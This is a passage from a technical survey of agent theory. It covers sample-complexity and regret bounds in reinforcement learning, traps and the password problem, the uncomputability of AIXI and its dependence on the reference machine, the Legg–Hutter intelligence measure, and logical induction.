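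The formula gives only the order of growth. Early guarantees also applied only with at least SA/(1 − γ)² queries, or 10⁸ in the second row. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reduced this minimum to about SA/(1 − γ), or 10⁶. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, found gaps in a 2013 version of Azar and colleagues' lower-bound proof and supplied a new one. They also proved a matching upper bound, which establishes that the logarithmic factor is log(SA/δ) for agents that fix the number of queries in advance. The constants in the two bounds are still far apart. For the second row and 95% confidence, their theorems imply that 2 × 10¹⁴ queries are always enough and that fewer than about 1.4 million are not always enough.

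Lattimore and Hutter obtain a bound of the same order for an agent without a simulator, if each action has at most two possible next states and the agent knows which ones. They think this restriction is probably unnecessary. Their lower bound, also of this order, applies to every learner. At one step per second, 10¹⁰ bad steps would take more than 300 years.

### Worlds with too many states

All these bounds grow with the number of states, which doubles with every additional yes-or-no feature. A room with *n* lamps has 2ⁿ states, or about a billion for 30 lamps. An agent that must learn about each state separately would need far too much experience. People manage in rooms with far more than 30 objects, so they must be relying on some structure in the world.

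An agent can need far less experience if each object in its environment depends on only a few others. Suppose there are 30 lamps, each either on or off, and 10 actions, and each lamp's next setting depends only on the action, its current setting and one neighbour's. The agent then has to learn 30 × 10 × 4 = 1,200 probabilities. Without this structure, it would have to learn about each of roughly 10¹⁰ state-action pairs separately. Strehl and colleagues list several kinds of structure, including this one, for which researchers have found exponential savings in experience.

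An agent can also ignore differences that don't matter. Abel (2019), in *Concepts in Bounded Rationality*, argues that an agent with limited resources must have good concepts to be rational. Good concepts are simple enough to make learning and planning easy, but still distinguish the states that call for different actions. Someone who wants to read may need to distinguish only two states, reading lamp on and off. Like any of Savage's small worlds, this one may leave out something that matters, such as other lamps that can overload the circuit.

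### Good but not optimal

An agent can also need less experience because it aims lower. The simplest way is to accept a larger ε, since ten times the tolerance requires a hundredth of the samples. The agent can also aim only to match the best policy in a limited class. Suppose the robot's owner is choosing between two policies that each score between 0 and 1 a day. Trying each for about 900 days is enough to pick one whose average score is within 0.1 of the better one's, with 95% confidence, however many states the world has. Learning is efficient in this sense when the experience needed depends on the complexity of the policy class, not the complexity of the world.

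*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the size of a policy class by the largest number of different state–action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step of a deterministic world. Even with a simulator, the number of samples needed must grow with this count divided by ε². The count is at most 2 for a class of two policies, but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the class of all ways to make 20 yes-or-no choices in a row.

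Kakade describes a similar drawback in methods by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng. The number of samples these methods need does not grow with the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon, which Kakade calls an "important, yet harsh, tradeoff". Kakade's own algorithms avoid both kinds of growth, but the policies they find are good only relative to a chosen distribution of starting states.

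### Regret and the size of the world

Unlike the count of bad steps, regret also shows how bad they are. Without discounting, it depends on how long the agent needs to get around. For any two states, take the average number of steps from one to the other under the quickest policy. The diameter D is the largest of these numbers. In 2010 Peter Auer, Thomas Jaksch and Ronald Ortner proved that the regret of their algorithm UCRL2 after T steps is at most of order

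$$D\,S\sqrt{A\,T},$$

up to logarithms. The algorithm considers all MDPs that fit its data and acts as if the one with the highest reward were true. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee less than order √(DSAT). Both expressions grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per step falls towards zero. For 100 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, and again without constants, the upper bound falls below 0.1 per step after 4 × 10⁸ steps and the lower bound after 4 × 10⁵.

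The diameter D can make a problem look harder than it is. A warehouse robot that earns about the same in every aisle loses little by starting in the wrong one, even if crossing the building takes an hour. Newer bounds therefore replace D with the bias span H, the most that the starting state can change an optimal policy's long-run total reward. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) states that H is never larger than D. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) gives a tractable algorithm with regret of order √(HSAT), the best possible. Zurek and Chen show that an agent with a simulator needs about SAH/ε² queries to come within ε of the best average reward.

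### Any finite list of environments

In an MDP the agent can return to a state and try again. If the future may depend on the entire past, no situation ever repeats. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this and assume only that the true environment is on a list of N candidates. Their algorithm, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), acts nearly optimally except for a number of steps of order

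$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\log^2 N,$$

leaving out smaller logarithmic terms.

MERL tests predictions about reward, because it can't count how often an action leads to a given state. It looks for the two environments on the list whose predictions differ most about how much reward some policy will collect over the next stretch of time. If the predictions differ by more than ε/4, the agent follows that policy and observes the reward. Suppose one environment predicts 8 and the other 3. If the agent keeps getting about 3, the shortfalls count against the first environment until chance can no longer plausibly explain them, and the agent crosses it off. Once no two remaining environments differ by more than ε/4 in their predictions for any policy that is optimal in one of them, the agent can safely pick any remaining environment and follow its best policy.

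For some lists, the experience an agent needs grows in proportion to N. Suppose there are N actions, one of them slightly better than the rest, and each environment on the list has a different best action. Trying one action reveals nothing about the others, so the agent must test them all. Lattimore and colleagues show that this requires as many steps as their upper bound, apart from logarithmic factors. Other lists are much easier than the bound suggests. If the environments differ only in which of 20 switches work, there are about a million of them, but the agent can identify the right one by trying each switch once.

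An infinite class can still be learnable if a finite number of its environments represent it well enough. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value between them for any policy after any history. N is then the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class. Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with an unknown probability between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. A difference of 0.1 in the probability changes the machine's value by 1, so five balls of radius 1 cover the class. A class is *compact* if, roughly, a finite number of balls can cover it however small the balls are.

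Without compactness there may be no finite bound. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.5, while the right one gives nothing until some unknown day and 1 from then on, or gives nothing forever. If the agent eventually stops checking the right button, it may miss the change and lose 0.5 a day forever. If it never stops checking and the right button never gives a reward, it makes infinitely many bad choices. According to Lattimore and colleagues, the class of all computable environments has no finite bound either.

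### A mistake that nobody can undo

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents, describes two obstacles to learning that remain even with unlimited computing power. One is the trap, a transition that the agent can't undo. Suppose that in environment 1, action A leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and action B to 0 forever, and that in environment 2 it is the other way round. The agent chooses once and doesn't know which environment it is in. If it picks A with probability *p*, its expected regret after T steps is

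$$(1-p)\,T \ \text{ in environment 1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p\,T \ \text{ in environment 2}.$$

These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. In the worse case, then, every learner loses an average of at least ½ per step, however long it runs.

Yet the sample complexity of this problem is at most one step. Nothing the agent does after its first choice matters, so it counts as optimal from then on, even if it earns nothing. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some classes of environments, an agent would minimise its sample complexity by heading straight for a trap, where it can't make any more mistakes. They consider this a flaw in the measure. MERL's guarantee therefore holds in environments with traps, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will avoid them.

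Regret bounds that depend on the diameter exclude environments with traps, because the diameter is infinite if the agent can't get back to a state it has left. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues that excluding traps is unrealistic, since actions such as jumping off a cliff are often irreversible. Actions toward other agents can also be irreversible, because those agents remember them. A simulator removes the danger by letting the agent make such mistakes in simulation, but building one requires someone to know enough about the traps already. Assuming a simulator, *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) gives the first bounds for the average-reward case that allow any MDP, including those with traps.

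### The password

The other obstacle arises even without traps. Suppose a terminal has a password of *n* binary digits, and the agent enters one digit at a time. After *n* digits, the terminal either lets the agent in and gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays, or clears the entry so that the agent can try again. Someone who knew the password could get from any state to any other in about 2*n* steps, so the diameter is small. The description is also short, since it needs only a few rules and the *n* digits.

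No regret bound of the form C*n*ᵏTᶜ is possible, where C, *k* and *c* are constants and *c* is less than 1. The agent can try at most half of the 2ⁿ passwords in T = *n*2ⁿ⁻¹ steps. If the password is random, the agent has at least an even chance of earning nothing in that time, so its expected regret is nearly T/2 or more. The bound would then require T¹⁻ᶜ to be at most about 2C*n*ᵏ, but T¹⁻ᶜ grows exponentially with *n*.

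To find 40 digits, the agent needs about 2 × 10¹³ steps on average, or 700,000 years at one step per second. If the terminal cleared the entry at the first wrong digit, the agent could find the digits one by one and would need at most 860 steps. The two terminals have equally short descriptions, so a structured world is easier to learn only if the structure lets the agent learn the world's parts separately.

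### On average or in every environment

If every password is equally likely, an agent that doesn't know the right one can do no better than to try them one after another. This strategy is optimal by the Bayesian standard, which averages performance over a prior (the probability the agent gives each environment beforehand). But it does very badly by the standard of a per-environment guarantee, which compares the agent with one that knows the password.

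The two standards can also lead to different actions. If environment 1 of the trap has a prior probability of 0.99, the Bayesian choice is A, which earns 0.99 per step on average but nothing in environment 2. To limit the loss in the worse environment, the agent should toss a coin, which earns ½ per step on average in both.

If a bound on regret holds in every environment, it also holds on average under any prior. A bound on average regret gives a weaker guarantee for individual environments. Regret measured against the best policy for each environment is never negative, so if its average over the prior is *r*, regret in an environment with prior probability *w* is at most *r*/*w*. For example, an average regret of 10 allows a regret of 10,000 in an environment with prior probability 0.001.

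*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues for per-environment guarantees because we observe only one universe, and doing well on average over many doesn't ensure doing well in ours. It also notes that human abilities evolved for gathering berries and escaping lions but also work for designing rockets, which suggests that they depend on more than doing well on average over ancestral environments. Strehl and colleagues have a practical reason to avoid the Bayesian standard. Computing the best way to explore under a prior is feasible only in special cases, such as choosing among slot machines.

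The trap is still a strong argument for keeping the Bayesian standard, which determines what the agent should do even when no per-environment guarantee is possible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes the trap and password problems to the way researchers usually define such guarantees, not to the agents. It treats as a separate problem the nonrealizable case, in which the true environment isn't among those the agent considers.

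## How uncomputable the universal agent is, from 2000

An agent is less likely to face the nonrealizable case if it considers more environments. At the extreme, it could consider every environment that a computer can simulate. Hutter (2000) defined such an agent, now called AIXI, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. It combines maximising expected reward with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

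### A prior over all programs

Solomonoff treated each hypothesis as a program for a fixed *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^−ℓ, the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit. Suppose a button has returned 1 on each of ten presses. A 20-bit program simulates a button that always returns 1, and a 26-bit program simulates one that returns 1 ten times and then stops. Both fit the data, but the first has 64 times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, the probability that the next press returns 1 would be 64/65.

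For AIXI, the programs also take the agent's actions as input. At step *k* of a life of *m* steps, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1 \dots a_m) = e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here *a* stands for actions and *e* for what the agent perceives, which includes a reward *r*. The sum on the far right adds up the weights of all programs *q* that print these perceptions when given these actions. The bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the agent might perceive and pick the best action at every later step, much like working backwards through an MDP.

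Predictions from Solomonoff's prior quickly become accurate. If a program of 100 bits describes the true environment, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most about 69 on average, apart from a constant that depends on the reference machine. The predictions can therefore be off by 0.1 or more at only about 6,900 steps on average, however long the agent runs. But this bound covers only the consequences of actions the agent takes. An agent that keeps entering wrong passwords can correctly predict almost every rejection and still earn nothing, so Hutter found no useful bound on lost reward that depends only on the length of the environment's description.

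AIXI shows what an agent could do if experience were its only limit. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the example of a message encrypted with a public key. Decrypting it means finding the prime factors of a very large number. A short program can do that by trying all the candidates, so AIXI needs very little experience to learn to decrypt messages. AIXI's formula does not account for the immense amount of computation this would take.

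### Why no program can run it

AIXI is uncomputable because of its prior. To find the weight of a history, we need to know which programs print it, and some programs run for a long time without printing anything. No algorithm can always tell whether such a program will ever print the next symbol. The maximisation is computable but very long. With two actions, four possible perceptions and 20 steps left, it covers 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible futures.

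Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine. Suppose some program did compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then simulate it and act as an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight, say one in a million. AIXI receives only 0 in this environment and learns to predict its own rewards, so the average reward it expects falls towards zero. The environment fits everything AIXI has seen, so its weight stays at one in a million or more, and the expected average reward from deviating is at least that high. Once AIXI expects less than that from not deviating, it should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

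Some uncomputable problems are harder than others:

- A problem is *computable* if a program always stops with the right answer.
- It is *limit-computable* if a program can keep guessing and eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody may know when it has. For example, to find out whether a given program ever stops, we can guess "no" and switch to "yes" if it does.
- At higher levels, no such sequence of guesses always settles on the right answer. One example is whether a program stops on every possible input. Solving these problems would take an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions from a lower level.

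Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it and it couldn't guide practical research. They obtain these upper limits:

| Agent | Always takes a best action | Stays within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
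| AIXI without a fixed lifetime, original definition | At most two levels above | At most one level above |
| AIXI without a fixed lifetime, revised definition | At most one level above | Limit-computable |

For some reference machines, they also prove that the agents in the third row are not limit-computable.

An agent that insists on the best action may never settle on one when two are tied. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, first one and then the other may be slightly ahead as the estimates of their values improve, and the agent may keep switching. An agent that switches only when the other action is ahead by 0.01 eventually stops switching, and loses little value. The margin can shrink towards zero over the agent's life.

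### Environments that stop

The original definition has a second problem with programs that print for a while and then stop or keep running without printing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that no algorithm can filter these programs out. Because of them, the probabilities of the agent's possible next perceptions add up to less than 1. The original definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues without further reward. The original agent chooses the second action. The revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, which also makes the agent easier to approximate.

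The meaning of the missing probability isn't obvious. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but half the time the environment stops before the risky action's reward arrives. Rewards count for ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth ⅔ if we count every reward received, and 0 by the original definition. If we instead assume that the missing probability reflects gaps in the agent's predictions and rescale the rest to add up to 1, taking the risk is worth 2. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for that and consider it equally natural to interpret it as complete ignorance about what comes next.

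### An answer without a stopping time

Limit-computability is much weaker than computability. We could run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight to the total when it prints the agent's history. At any moment, this gives a provisional choice of action. But a short program that has printed nothing for a year may print that history tomorrow, and its weight may be large enough to reverse the choice. Leike and Hutter prove that on some reference machines even approximately optimal AIXI is not computable, so on those machines we can't always calculate how long to wait for the final choice. Hutter had already written that "one can never be sure" of having reached the correct output, and that convergence is too slow for practical use.

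*Reflective* AIXI, a later variant, is easier to approximate. AIXI is uncomputable, so its hypotheses generally exclude environments that contain another AIXI. Reflective AIXI also considers programs that can consult a special oracle, which lets it reason about agents as powerful as itself. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one such oracle is limit-computable, so a program that makes random choices can approximate reflective AIXI and give a provisional answer at any time. Nobody has shown that exact AIXI can be approximated this way. As before, the provisional answer comes with no sign of how close it is to the final one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the oracle result from binary symbols to larger alphabets.

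### AIXI*tl*

Hutter also described a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most time *t* per step. Each program proposes an action and states how much reward it expects. A program could win by exaggerating, so AIXI*tl* admits only those with a proof that they never claim more than their true expected reward under the universal prior. It works as follows:

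1. Write out every string of a fixed length *p*, check which ones are valid proofs that some program never exaggerates, and keep those programs.
2. Discard any program longer than *l* bits.
3. At each step, run every remaining program for time *t*.
4. Take the action of the program that claims the highest reward, and repeat from the third stage.

The setup takes time of order *p*²2ᵖ, and each later step takes time of order 2ˡ*t*. With a limit of 100 bits, a program can be only about as long as a 12-letter word. If every 100-bit string were an admissible program and each ran for a millisecond, a single step would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. Setup normally takes even longer, because proofs are usually much longer than the programs they are about. With proofs of 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings to check.

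In Russell and Subramanian's asymptotic bounded optimality, a program may need a machine that is faster by a constant factor. AIXI*tl* has a similar guarantee, but the factor is 2ˡ. Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* always claims at least as much reward as any admissible program within its limits, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it earns a high reward. If one program would earn 0.9 but can justify a claim of only 0.3, and another would earn 0.5 and claims 0.4, AIXI*tl* follows the second. It may also switch programs halfway through a plan. Hutter acknowledges that AIXI*tl* doesn't solve the problem of building an intelligent machine in practice, but considers it progress to have reduced that problem to one of computation.

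### Counting work as well as length

A simpler approach would be to limit the running time of the programs in the prior. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's first report on AIXI, discusses such priors. They work for predicting a sequence the agent can't influence, but Hutter reports that they fail for AIXI. Researchers later looked for tractable replacements.

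*From Grind to Grasp* takes up a related problem, which is that a short description of an environment may require an enormous amount of computation to use. The paper defines *work-bounded complexity* as the length of the shortest additional input with which a system, in its current state, can reach a given level of performance within a given amount of work. Suppose a program has to find a 40-digit binary password by testing candidates in order, and can test as many as it likes without penalty. The instructions for the search are short, so by the usual measure the task is simple. The work-bounded measure depends on how many tests the program can afford:

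| Tests the program can afford | Digits it must be told |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 1,024 | 30 |
| About 1 million | 20 |
| About 1.1 trillion | 0 |

The measure also falls when the system has stored useful results from earlier work, which the universal prior doesn't account for. But it applies to only one task and one system at a time and doesn't give the probability of any environment, so it isn't a replacement for that prior.

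### Bad reference machines

AIXI's only adjustable parameters are its lifetime, its possible actions and perceptions, and the reference machine. In 2000 Hutter thought that the choice of machine mattered only "slightly". For prediction this is true in the sense that switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant. If the new machine can run the old one's programs after reading a 50-bit translator, no program gets more than 50 bits longer, which limits the extra errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that nothing similar holds for AIXI's actions.

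One construction makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions. Suppose the agent has two buttons and runs for 1,000 steps. The machine reads 1,000 random bits before the rest of the program and uses one for each step to determine whether to swap the buttons. Each button is then equally likely to have either effect, so every policy is optimal.

The other construction, the *dogmatic prior*, makes AIXI follow any computable policy π we choose. The machine assigns a large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. For a tolerance of 0.01, the agent assigns this environment a probability of about 0.99. Departing from π then has an expected average reward below 0.01, even if it would earn the maximum in every other environment. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from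 doing so.

Experience never corrects the mistake, because the threatening environment and the ordinary ones make the same predictions as long as the agent follows π. The agent can learn that the punishment doesn't exist only by departing from π and risking it. If π predicts one bit in three correctly, for instance, AIXI does worse than random guessing. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead does predict well, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

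### The Legg–Hutter measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,$$

where V is the policy's value in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *w* is the weight of that environment in the universal prior. AIXI maximises this same sum, so it has the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine. The difference between AIXI's score and another agent's then looks like a natural measure of how far the other agent falls short of the ideal.

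The results on bad priors undermine this use of the measure. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like. AIXI can also do very badly on a machine other than its own. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left button. Another machine can give weight 0.999 to an environment where pressing left first leads to a reward of 0 forever and pressing right first leads to a reward of 1 forever. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that presses right first scores at least 0.999.

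Even on a fixed machine, we can infer little from a high score about what an agent does later in life. If each reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, everything after step 459 contributes less than 0.01 to the score. A program with a table of AIXI's actions for the first 459 steps would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI, whatever it did afterwards. Such a table exists, although it would be unimaginably large and nobody could compute it. The score also doesn't depend on how much an agent computes, as *From Grind to Grasp* points out, so two programs with the same behaviour get the same score even if one does a million times as much computation.

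Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

### Can AIXI still serve as the ideal?

Nobody has yet found a good definition of "natural" to support the objection that the machines in these proofs are contrived and that a natural machine would give sensible results. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard one. This excludes the indifference machine, which needs 1,000 extra bits to run ordinary programs if the agent lives for 1,000 steps. But a dogmatic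 machine with a tolerance of 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits, and the translator in the other direction, which has to describe the policy, is very short if the policy is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter also point out that somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

A second reply is to change the agent so that it explores more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds to AIXI a drive to acquire knowledge. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero, for any choice of reference machine. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable agent based on it. The guarantee requires the agent to explore even when it expects this to lose a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous. As with sample complexity, an agent can do well by this standard by falling into a trap.

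The choice of prior matters less in narrower classes of environments. In MDPs without traps, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead eventually does as well as possible, even with a bad prior. But restricting the environments this way sacrifices the universality that was the reason for defining AIXI.

Defenders can also accept that AIXI depends on the choice of reference machine and still use it as an ideal. Leike and Hutter themselves write that it may remain a "gold standard", but call it a relative theory of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes universal AI as the "theoretically well understood" endpoint of machine intelligence. That description fits the theory's definition and much of what researchers have proved about its computability. But each reference machine defines a different endpoint,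 and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another.

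## Beliefs and choices about facts too hard to compute, from 2016

A bettor who gives each possible value of a digit of π a probability of 0.1 can be made to lose for certain, but only by a bookmaker who knows the digit, and no bookmaker could compute a remote enough digit in time. Three theories published since 2016 build on this observation by requiring an agent to avoid only those mistakes that some feasible procedure could detect, where "feasible" usually means running in polynomial time.

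### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, set a standard for an agent that revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences every day. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the agent must buy and sell shares at its own prices. A theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms, such as those of arithmetic, and publishes more theorems each day.

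A *trader* is a program that places orders based on the prices so far. It may take an amount of time polynomial in *n* to prepare its orders for day *n*. Let T*ᵢ*(φ) be the number of shares in sentence φ that it buys on day *i* (negative if it sells), and P*ᵢ*(φ) the price. If W is an assignment of 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence, the trader's total gain by day *n* is

$$\sum_{i \le n}\sum_{\varphi} T_i(\varphi)\,\big(W(\varphi) - P_i(\varphi)\big).$$

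Nobody knows on day *n* which W is right, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider every W that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if, over all days and all such W, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains have no limit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Hacking also counted only the cases an agent had not yet ruled out. Here the theorem prover rules cases out instead of the agent, so the agent can't avoid the standard by refusing to think.

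Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks a loss only until the theorem prover publishes the sentence, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B has a proof, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents together cost $5 and are worth at least $10 under every remaining W.

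A logical inductor can make any finite number of mistakes, because the logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited gains by a trader betting against it. A Dutch book, by contrast, requires only a single sure loss.

### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices for any theorem prover. This is difficult because the prices depend on the traders' orders and the orders depend on the prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more, no price stops the trading. Orders must therefore vary continuously with prices. A trader could buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51 cents, and trade proportionally less in between, so that it does nothing at 50 cents.

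The construction has three parts:

1. List all polynomial-time traders. Make copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down each copy's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget.
2. Combine all the copies into one big trader. The copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has weight 2^−(*k*+*b*), and trader *k* joins on day *k*. With these weights the combined trader can never lose more than $2.
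3. On each day *n*, search through all possible lists of prices for one at which the combined trader gains at most 2^−*n* dollars that day, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such a list always exists, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. At these prices, the combined trader buys almost nothing except at close to $1 and sells almost nothing except at close to $0.

The combined trader's total gain is at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1. No single trader can gain without limit, because the combined trader would then do so too. For example, the tenth trader's $5 copy has a weight of 2⁻¹⁵. The other copies can offset at most $2 of its contribution, so that copy can never gain more than 3 × 2¹⁵ dollars, or about $98,000. This limit satisfies the criterion but still allows many mispriced sentences.

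### Coherence in the limit

Every price in a logical inductor eventually converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high one, and gain more than 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent. They are $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and if sentences A and B provably exclude each other, the price of "A or B" is the sum of their prices. Otherwise a trader could wait for a proof of the relevant theorem and then profit from the discrepancy every day.

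A program's beliefs can't be fully coherent on any particular day. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites Gödel's result that no program can extend a rich enough logical system into a consistent one that decides every sentence. A program that computed coherent probabilities for all sentences could build such an extension by going through the sentences one by one and accepting each sentence or its negation, whichever was reasonably likely given those it had already accepted.

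In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine which requirements cause the problem. If every truth of arithmetic must have probability 1, not even a formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. If only provable sentences must have probability 1, a formula can define them, but no program can compute them.

### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

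Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee, since an agent can eventually get every theorem right by waiting for its proof. Logical inductors also learn to price sentences correctly before anyone proves them. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but takes longer and longer to run, and no general proof of this pattern exists. For each input *n*, the sentence "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program proves it. If the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* were below 99 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least a cent and repeat. The price on day *n* therefore approaches $1, even if running the program on input *n* would take a million years. By a similar argument, the sum of the prices for the three separate outputs also approaches $1.

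Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof, and G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. Once Hardy has verified enough of these claims, he can reasonably trust the next one before he has a proof.

For the digits of π, they use a theorem about sequences that look random. Suppose no feasible rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions where the digit 7 appears more or less than 10% of the time. The price of "the digit at the *n*th chosen position is 7" then approaches 10 cents and stays there until there is time to compute the digit. This gives Savage's bettor a reason to value a guess at one tenth of the prize. However, the theorem assumes the digits are unpredictable, and Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no proof of this in 2023.

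The calibration theorem covers any list of sentences that a program can write down quickly and that the axioms prove or disprove. If the market prices infinitely many of them at about 80 cents, and the fraction of these that are true settles down, it settles at about 80%. But the fraction may never settle. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group are true if some remote digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence. But if the fourth group is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the fifth is false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the fraction keeps returning close to 50%. A related theorem guarantees that the average error always tends to zero on sentences spaced far enough apart that each answer is available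 before the market prices the next.

### Objections to logical induction

These guarantees come without deadlines, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute them. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every price below $1, a deadline after which the sentence must stay above that price if it is provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, but no program can do this for every sentence.

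The algorithm also wastes computation, since it finds each day's prices by brute-force search. It can't focus its computation on a question someone cares about, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its inventors call it "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of uncertainty about logic.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction ignores the structure of sentences about "some" and "every" number. This is only partly right, because the theorem prover will output "if 7 has property F, then some number has property F", and the limiting prices are consistent with it. But the price of "some number has F" need not equal the limit of the prices of "one of the first *n* numbers has F". No logical inductor could meet this requirement, because it would force every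 truth of arithmetic to have probability 1, and by Mercier and colleagues' result no formula could then define the limiting prices.

They also object that logical induction depends on a choice of axioms and gives no reason to trust those axioms. They propose a market that doesn't use axioms. The owner of a share in "some number has F" may choose a finite list of numbers and exchange the share for one in "a number on this list has F". For "every number has F", the opponent chooses the list. After enough exchanges, the share is in a claim that anyone can check by calculation.

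Paying according to what is true among the first *t* numbers, with *t* growing every day, would be simpler, but it would reward some false sentences. For example, "some number is at least as large as every number" is true among the first *t* numbers for every *t*, but false in general. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment scheme converges to the truth for all sentences with four or more alternations of "some" and "every". Their market avoids this difficulty by changing what a price means. In this market, a trader who is sure that an example exists, but doesn't know how far to look for it, has little reason to pay much for the share.

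### Estimates that no feasible rival beats

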